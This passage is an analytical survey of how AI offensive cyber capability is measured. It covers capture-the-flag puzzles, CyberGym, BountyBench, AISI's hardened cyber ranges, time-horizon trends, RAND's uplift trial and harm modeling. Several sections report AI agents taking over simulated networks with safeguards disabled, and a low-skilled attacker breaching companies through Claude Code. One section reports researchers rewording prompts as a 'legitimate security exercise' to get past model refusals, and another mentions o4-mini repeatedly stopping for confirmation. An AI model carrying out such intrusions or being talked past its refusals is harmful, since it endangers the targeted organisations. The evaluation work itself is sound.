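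Zhang, Perry and colleagues graded the difficulty of 40 puzzles by how long the first human team took to solve each one in competition. The times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the puzzles unaided, and no model solved one that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. An ordinary professional would probably take longer than the first team, which was the fastest of many.

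The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own set of puzzles. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score differs by 4.4 percentage points between the two reports, more than the 2.8 points between the two models in the later one, so their order is weak evidence of which is more capable.

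A solved puzzle shows that the agent can find and use a flaw planted for it to find. The agent knows a flaw exists, has the relevant files, and usually needs only one main skill, and nobody is watching for intruders. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) gave puzzles' lack of realism, complexity and defensive monitoring as reasons for AISI's move to ranges.

### Flaws from real software

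*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 widely used open-source projects. All were memory errors that Google's automated testing service had found and the projects had since fixed. In the main task, the agent receives the old code, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The paper cites earlier research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

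OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered 9.4% of the flaws when given the short description and 3.5% without it. The main task is therefore more like attacking an already announced flaw, which real attackers do attempt, than searching for new ones.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 did best, scoring 22% on a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026, Machine Heart's *How GPT-5.5-Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* was reporting 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. These scores are only loosely comparable because developers run the tests themselves. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) tested open models in the same set-up but had to take the closed models' scores from their developers. Secondary reports also disagree about which model scored 81.8%. Machine Heart says it was GPT-5.5, while CyberMaterial says it was a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

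Crashing a program is usually only the start of an attack, since an intruder normally wants to control the program or read its data. ExploitGym, a test that requires a full exploit, is much harder. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on it, less than half its CyberGym score.

To test AI agents in conditions closer to real use, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set up 25 systems by hand for *BountyBench*, with servers and databases. They chose 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. In the "detect" task, the agent must find a flaw and write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on at least one repaired version. In the "exploit" task, it receives details of one flaw and must use it to produce a specified effect, such as deleting another user's project. In the "patch" task, it must repair the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

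With up to three attempts, the best agents in 2025 detected only 5 of the 40 flaws, but exploited 27 and repaired 36. Agents in the repair task were told what was wrong, so the scores don't show that AI favours defenders. The prices are what companies paid for reports, and a criminal might gain far more or far less from an attack. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also covers the whole process from discovery to repair.

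### The Last Ones

Each of these tests isolates one part of an attack. AISI built its range "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could combine many parts. The range simulates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking full control of it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in from outside. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A run counts as solved only if the agent completes all 32 steps, but AISI also reports the average number completed.

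| Model | Runs solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported |

These results date from April and May 2026. The agents had up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each run.

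Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model solves 3 of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%. The newer Mythos version may therefore be no better at this range than the first. It was, however, the first model to solve AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

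Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The first Mythos version failed this test because it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the result doesn't measure how well that version could attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI made no stronger claim because neither test network had defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize an agent for setting off alarms.

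### A range with locks on the doors

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy". According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The agent starts with a network connection and no passwords, and passes if it gains administrative control of the research network's Windows machines.

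Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

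The result is better evidence about an intruder who is already inside the network than about one trying to get in, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had meant them to compromise outer machines first. One of Windows's stronger protections was also turned off because it did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was responding to the attacks.

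Other simplifications may have made the simulated network easier or harder to attack than a real one. It was small, with no real users or ageing equipment, so it lacked some of the weaknesses that attackers rely on in real companies. It also lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, which might have been easier or harder to attack. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, thinks the network may have been more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

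Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls its range hardened. The two results need not conflict, since evaluators have no common standard for "hardened", and the head start in Zero Energy may explain some of the difference.

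### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Scores from different tests are hard to combine, so AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its puzzle suite, then measures how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes. That figure applies to tasks like those in the suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

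AISI then fits a curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. The UK government published that figure the next month in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year.

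Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon would take about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, already completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

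Because of those successes, AISI could no longer measure the horizon properly. To find the task length at which success falls to 80%, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails, and AISI had hardly any left. AISI says it can't tell whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but it depends on how long each task is assumed to take a human. AISI timed humans on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only a few people had attempted the six longest tasks, and if experts overestimated the time those require, the newest models' horizons would be too long.

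Other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, that found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus's estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The agreement between groups gives some confidence in the pace, but they all assume that the time a person needs for a task is a fair measure of its difficulty for a machine. AISI admits that some tasks people do quickly are hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy.

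### What makes a score too high

A model may have seen a test's answers during training, because solutions to old puzzles and fixes for old software flaws are often public. Zhang, Perry and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Claude 3 beat the median human score in a 2022 student competition but earned no points in the 2023 edition, which took place after the model's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures, reports a similar drop for the recent model of that name, which scored 100% on an exploit test but 39% on one that testers had rebuilt without historical flaws. The rebuilt test may also be harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole difference.

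Wang and colleagues looked for leakage in CyberGym by comparing each model's success rate on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the four models, though GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. The sample of 142 newer flaws is too small to show whether that gap is chance or a real effect. Researchers can't repeat the check on the newest models, because all of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 2025 and later training data could include any of them.

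The absence of defenders probably matters more than leaked answers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 NCSC remark that current models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test on simulated networks, also found that agents left warning signals when defences were active. A human team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy and cut the agent off.

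Newer models are not clearly better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%. Someone who looked only at undefended tests would see that improvement but miss the weakness in evasion.

### What makes a score too low

The computing budget has a large effect on how well a model performs in tests. GPT-5 scored 7.7% on CyberGym with minimal reasoning and 22% when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length. On AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have helped further. AISI limits the time-horizon tests to only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

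A determined attacker can afford to spend more than a single test run costs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run through Zero Energy cost about a sixth of the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its lowest rank of attacker. However, that attacker would first need access to the network and a model without safeguards.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles with one attempt and 17.5% with the best of three. Different agents also succeed on different tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four scaffolds that had similar scores, and together the four succeeded on 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. An attacker can combine tools too, and failed attempts matter little if nobody notices them.

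The choice of tools can help one model and hinder another. In Cybench's three-attempt tests, a more flexible way of controlling the computer raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Testers who give every model the same tools treat the models equally, but they may underestimate those that would do better with different tools. Anthropic describes research in which six models attacked ten simulated networks with a toolkit called Incalmo. With it, all six at least partly succeeded in a simulation of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. None of the ten networks had active defences.

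A model can also fail because it declines to try. Zhang, Perry and colleagues met refusals in early experiments and reworded their instructions to describe the work as a legitimate security exercise, after which only two Claude models refused. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 2.5% on CyberGym, partly because it kept stopping to ask for confirmation when there was no user to reply. AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their safeguards disabled. The result therefore applies to an attacker who has stolen the weights or found a way round the safeguards, while a test with safeguards on would better measure what an ordinary customer could do. Both set-ups are valid, but a developer who uses one result for both threats will misjudge one of them.

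Scoring rules can also hide ability. In CyberGym, an input that also crashes the repaired program counts as a failure because it has not triggered the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such crashes and traced some of them to nine previously unreported flaws (zero-days). BountyBench's detect task can also miss the discovery of an unknown flaw. An exploit for such a flaw would work on the repaired versions too, and it passes only if it visibly disrupts the system.

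Results outside the tests suggest that the ability is real. Wang and colleagues used agents running on 2025 models to search 431 current open-source projects, and the agents found another 25 previously unknown flaws. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a cloud computing set-up. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

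Most published scores are more likely to be too low than too high for attacks on a poorly monitored network, because the attacker can spend more, try again and choose better tools. They could easily be too high for attacks on a network with an alert security team, and there are few public results for estimating by how much.

### Tests that have run out of room

Once the best models pass nearly every task, a test can no longer rank them or show how fast they are improving. AISI's puzzle suite has reached that point even on its longest tasks, and without a token limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Models still sometimes failed on AISI's first two ranges in May 2026, but those ranges have no defences, and AISI has said that such ranges will soon stop distinguishing the best models. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models now differ only in time and cost. Success rates on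 Irregular's challenges in network attack and in exploiting flaws are also at 100%. The CyberGym score was 85.6% in June 2026, which left a little room for improvement.

Tests that require a complete exploit for an unfamiliar flaw, or that require the agent to avoid detection, leave more room for scores to rise. Older and easier tests are still useful for measuring weaker models, and AISI uses its narrow tasks and cyber ranges to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

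Building a replacement test is slow and requires a guess about how good the next models will be. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between the range's networks and to test models from starting positions outside and inside the network.

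## How much does AI help an unskilled attacker?

Uplift is researchers' term for the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what the same person would achieve with ordinary tools, such as a search engine and free hacking software. If a person would complete 30% of a set of attacks without AI and 50% with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. An AI system's test score doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what a particular person could do without the system.

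An AI system that can complete half of a set of attacks on its own may add nothing for an expert who can already do them all, but help someone who can do none of them a great deal. A novice may also achieve less with the system than it can alone, by asking the wrong question or missing a wrong answer, while an expert may correct its mistakes and get further than either would separately. Researchers therefore have to test people as well as AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this in biology, comparing experts, novices without AI, AI systems alone, and novices with AI.

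The answer also depends on what counts as an ordinary tool. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's safety policy, which sets a threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what other public research or tools provide. If those tools include AI models that anyone can download, only the help a new model gives beyond those models counts as uplift. The policy doesn't define "material", so two people could accept the same measurement and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

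Researchers can't directly observe one person's uplift from AI, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, spend an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with a search engine and its Llama 3 model. In that design, practice, tiredness or an easier second challenge could look like an effect of AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who gets AI and comparing the groups, although it gives only an average for each kind of person. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that developers and governments increasingly base decisions about advanced AI on such studies.

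### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial of how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group worked without AI. RAND distinguished novices from "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cyber security. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack.

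On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Across skill tiers, the estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily fail to confirm even an 18-point gap. Suppose each group contained 39 novices, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points, which includes both no effect and a very large one. The comparison between tiers is even less certain. If the technical groups were the same size, and 50% finished without AI and 55% with it, the novices' uplift would be 13 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to 43 points.

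The harder chains provide even less evidence about whether AI helps people finish. Nearly everyone in both groups failed them, so AI could have helped people get much further without changing how many finished. But Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped with every task. They therefore advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

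Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The people who finished with AI may also differ from those who finished without it. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

Safeguards also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and about one in five of the whole AI group needed at least three follow-up attempts after a refusal. An attacker using a model without safeguards might therefore gain more.

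A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, avoided the problem of near-universal failure by counting the steps participants completed. It gave 38 novices tasks that a beginner might realistically attempt, and compared those who had AI-written code with those who had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, those with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared effects across the eight tasks, found a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it. Its interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no difference. Together the two studies suggest that mid-2025 AI helped novices somewhat, mostly with the early or easy parts of an attack.

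### When the agent does the work

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI could now solve the same challenges almost unaided. They gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

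This second study had no human participants and no control group, and an agent's score on its own normally can't reveal uplift. But the trial provides a baseline of close to zero for the harder chains, because nearly everyone without AI failed them. The agent needed almost nothing from its user, so a novice who could install and start it should do about as well as it did alone. The uplift from a 2026 agent on those chains may therefore approach 100 percentage points, for novices and technical participants alike.

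That inference is less certain because researchers typed the prompts. A real novice might give up when a process hangs, or never get the program running. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation is still daunting for some people, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. They also saw one model build on progress that a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money. Real attackers could do the same where a company has only partly repaired a breach, but in the study it means that at least one attempt had a head start.

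The later study used better models, different software around them, and no human participants. In the trial, people used AI as a chatbot. They had to understand its advice, type the commands, interpret the errors and decide what to ask next, and a novice could fail at any of these steps. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the errors itself. An agent that carries out its own advice removes much of the need for the user to understand it. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes modern AI as "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm, which fits the chatbots of 2025 better than it fits such agents.

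The RAND studies can't separate the effect of better models from that of better software, but other evidence suggests the software can matter a lot. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 only 15th of 18 models. When the firm added a software scaffold built for attacks, Sonnet 5 rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points. Researchers could separate the two effects by running 2025 models inside Claude Code and by giving novices 2026 models only as chatbots. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) have studied a related question in hacking competitions that allow three levels of AI autonomy.

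Part of the change comes from the roughly eight months between the newest models in the trial and the agents that replaced them. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task a model can handle would more than triple over that period. A trial with human participants takes months to run, analyse and review, so even a well-designed one may describe outdated AI by the time it is published. Its measurements of people working without AI stay useful for longer, and researchers can compare each new agent's results with them.

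The trial's conclusion still holds for the chatbots it tested, but a threat model that cited it in June 2026 as evidence that novices posed little danger would have applied it to the wrong kind of AI. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon, though nobody was defending the machines in their tests.

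At least one real attacker has worked in much the way the follow-up suggests. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which a man directed AI agents, mostly Claude Code, against his targets. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and the agent researched the target, looked for flaws and wrote the exploits. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies, but they don't show what he could have done without AI, so they can't be used to measure how much it helped him. They also don't confirm that he made any money. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a US think tank, compares the skills and resources behind an attack to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add missing rungs, and in this case it may have given the attacker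 what he needed to break in but not everything he needed to profit.

### NeuroGrid and the trouble with volunteers

A much larger comparison took place in November 2025, while RAND's trial was under way. Hack The Box, a company that sells cyber security training, held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, analyses the teams that attempted at least one challenge, of which 958 were human-only and 120 used AI agents supervised by people. The company reports that 73.3% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge, although its own count of 87 out of 120 AI teams gives 72.5%.

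The teams chose which group to join, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to enter with AI. A human team could try one puzzle and leave, but an AI team had to connect an agent to the competition, which would discourage casual entrants. Some AI entrants were not beginners. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes finishing fifth among the AI teams with BoxPwnr, his own automated hacking system, which found 38 of 45 flags while he only supervised.

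Selection could explain the gap in success rates if about 350 of the 517 human teams that solved nothing were casual entrants with no counterpart on the AI side, since removing them would make the rates equal. That is more than a third of all the human teams, which seems a lot, but a large public competition could attract that many. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams still did better, solving 27% of the challenges compared with 16% for human teams, but they may have been more skilled or more determined. Random assignment would have balanced such differences on average, which recruiting more volunteers cannot do.

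Hack The Box's headline figure, a solve rate 3.2 times higher for AI teams, also needs careful interpretation, because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. For example, if 50% of both groups solve an easy challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard one, the ratios are 1 and 5. Their average is 3, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 8% higher. This method keeps popular challenges from dominating the result, but it gives heavy weight to challenges that few teams solve.

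NeuroGrid may nevertheless help explain why RAND's two studies differ. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges with agents available in 2025, when RAND's participants were struggling with chatbots. The comparison is loose because the challenges and people were different, but it suggests that letting AI act on its own helped even before the 2026 models arrived.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

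Results from the NeuroGrid competition are mixed on whether AI helps weaker or stronger teams more. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained most. The speed results suggest the opposite, since top AI teams solved challenges about 4.1 times faster than top human teams, compared with 1.4 times faster across all teams that solved anything. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* even describes AI teams as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) took the competition as evidence that AI favours experienced teams.

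Some of the disagreement comes from whether improvement is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20% and experts' from 50% to 80%. Novices improve more as a ratio (4 times versus 1.6), but experts gain more percentage points (30 versus 15). The ratio also has less room to grow when the starting success rate is high, since a group that already solves 60% of the challenges can't improve by more than about 1.7 times. NeuroGrid's falling ratio would therefore be unsurprising even if AI helped the best teams a great deal.

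The rankings are also a poor guide to skill, because Hack The Box based them on competition results, which AI had already influenced. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5%. If the company applied the 5% cut-off to each group separately, the top AI group contained only six teams.

RAND's trial is better evidence on this question because it assigned AI at random and compared people of different backgrounds. It estimated larger gains for novices in both completion and speed, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If they sorted people by their results without AI, some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next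 time.

CyLab Academy (2026) reports that, in its competition data from 2021 to 2026, new students now arrive better prepared than any earlier group. But students who returned after AI tools became common improved at only about half the rate of earlier returners. The data are observational, so something other than AI may explain these results. If AI is the cause, it may be helping beginners do more without teaching them much, and an attacker in that position would be stuck whenever the AI agent was.

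The evidence that skilled attackers gain more from AI comes mostly from competitions and individual cases. *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, Hack The Box's later report on its 2026 benchmark, concludes that "AI amplified prepared teams. It did not replace them." However, Hack The Box sells training to such teams, and its year-to-year comparisons are rough because the mix of challenges changes. The state-sponsored group that automated most of its intrusions with Claude Code in 2025 is a more worrying example because it already had people to choose targets and set strategy, though nobody knows how much it would have achieved without AI.

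If an agent can finish an attack alone, a novice probably gains more than an expert, because both get much the same result and the novice started with less skill. If the agent gets stuck, only someone who can supply the missing step benefits fully, and that is more likely to be an expert. In November 2025, NeuroGrid's best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team, so skilled people still had something to contribute. By April 2026, agents could finish all of RAND's challenges with almost no help. For attacks of that difficulty on undefended machines, novices have probably gained the most. Experts are likely to gain more against well-defended targets, where agents still need help.

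## How do test results become estimates of harm?

Tests may show that an AI agent takes over a simulated network in every run, or that a novice finishes a hacking challenge in half the time with its help. To estimate how much damage the agent will do in the world, a developer also has to know how many attackers will use it, how often, against whom, and how much harm each successful attack will cause. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) criticized researchers for skipping those questions and treating a high test score as direct evidence of risk.

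### What capability tests leave out

Risk assessors in other fields usually identify a hazard, then estimate its frequency and consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a test of an AI model's hacking skill covers the hazard and only part of the frequency, because it measures how reliably the model performs a task but not whether attackers will use it. They expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise, or gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

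Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models write fluent emails cheaply, but phishing did not appear to surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service called Freenom. If losing free web addresses could reduce phishing that much, the labour of writing emails was probably not what had limited scammers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an older argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly a model writes would measure the wrong skill.

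The example is weaker than it looks, because a count of phishing reports would miss emails that had become more effective without becoming more numerous. The authors also allowed that attackers might be adopting AI slowly, and adoption has grown considerably since, including the espionage campaign that a state-sponsored group ran through Claude Code in 2025. Their objection to the method still holds, because estimating harm from a test score requires figures for adoption and impact, which capability tests don't provide.

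### Four factors that multiply

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published an attempt to supply those figures, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Swanda is one of its authors. For each type of attack, it estimates the expected harm in a year as

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

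The number of attackers and the number of attempts represent adoption, and the damage represents impact. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), states the same idea more generally, multiplying the frequency of an event by the probability that it leads to harm and by the size of the harm.

In an invented case, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. Suppose AI brings in another 50 gangs, raises the attempts per gang from 10 to 12, and raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm becomes $54 million a year, 2.7 times what it was.

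Errors multiply in the same way. If an analyst's estimates of all four factors are double the true values, the $20 million becomes $320 million. Estimates that are only 50% too high make the total about five times too high. Errors partly cancel when some estimates are too high and others too low. If each factor is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about four rather than sixteen. But one person's errors are seldom unrelated, because an expert who is alarmed about AI is likely to give high estimates for all four factors.

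### From nine scenarios to a simulation

SaferAI's researchers first combined types of attacker, target and method into possible scenarios, then dropped those that were unrealistic or nearly identical to others. They preferred attacks that had been common in the past and in which they expected AI to make a difference. This left nine scenarios, whose attackers they placed on RAND's OC scale.

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
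|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email fraud | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC3 | Denial of service (flooding a site with traffic) | Organisations with money or valuable data |
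| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial systems | Small infrastructure sites |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial systems | Large infrastructure sites |
| OC5 | Espionage | Government, defence and communications |

They then estimated each scenario's harm in a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. For this baseline they used police and government figures, security companies' reports and news coverage, mostly from the two or three years before attackers began using AI widely. One specialist reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers boast about their successes but don't mention their failures, and victims often hide what happened to them. As a result, nobody has good figures for how often a given step of an attack fails.

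To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps, using the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. They left out a tactic if failing at it would not stop the attack. An attacker has to succeed at every remaining step, so the model multiplies the chances of success at each one. If the attacker can try several methods at one step, the model uses the chance that at least one of them works.

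Next they needed an indicator of AI ability. They considered about two dozen published tests and rejected most of them, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model mark the answers. They chose Cybench's puzzles and BountyBench's real flaws, and ordered the tasks in each by difficulty. They defined a model's level as the hardest task it can solve, and assumed it can also solve every easier one. Real models don't always follow this order, and neither test covers social engineering, but the ordering let the researchers ask experts how a specific level of AI ability would change the number of gangs, or the chance that an attacker gets into the network.

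The answers came from expert elicitation, a structured way to collect numerical estimates, and their uncertainty, from specialists. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, had ten factors with five levels of AI ability for each, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security experts and asked one human specialist to look for implausible values.

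Finally, a computer turned each expert's answers into probability distributions. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value for every factor and calculating the yearly harm, which produced a range of possible totals. Each run used a single expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimate of the number of gangs was combined only with the same pessimist's estimate of the damage.

### What the nine experts disagreed about

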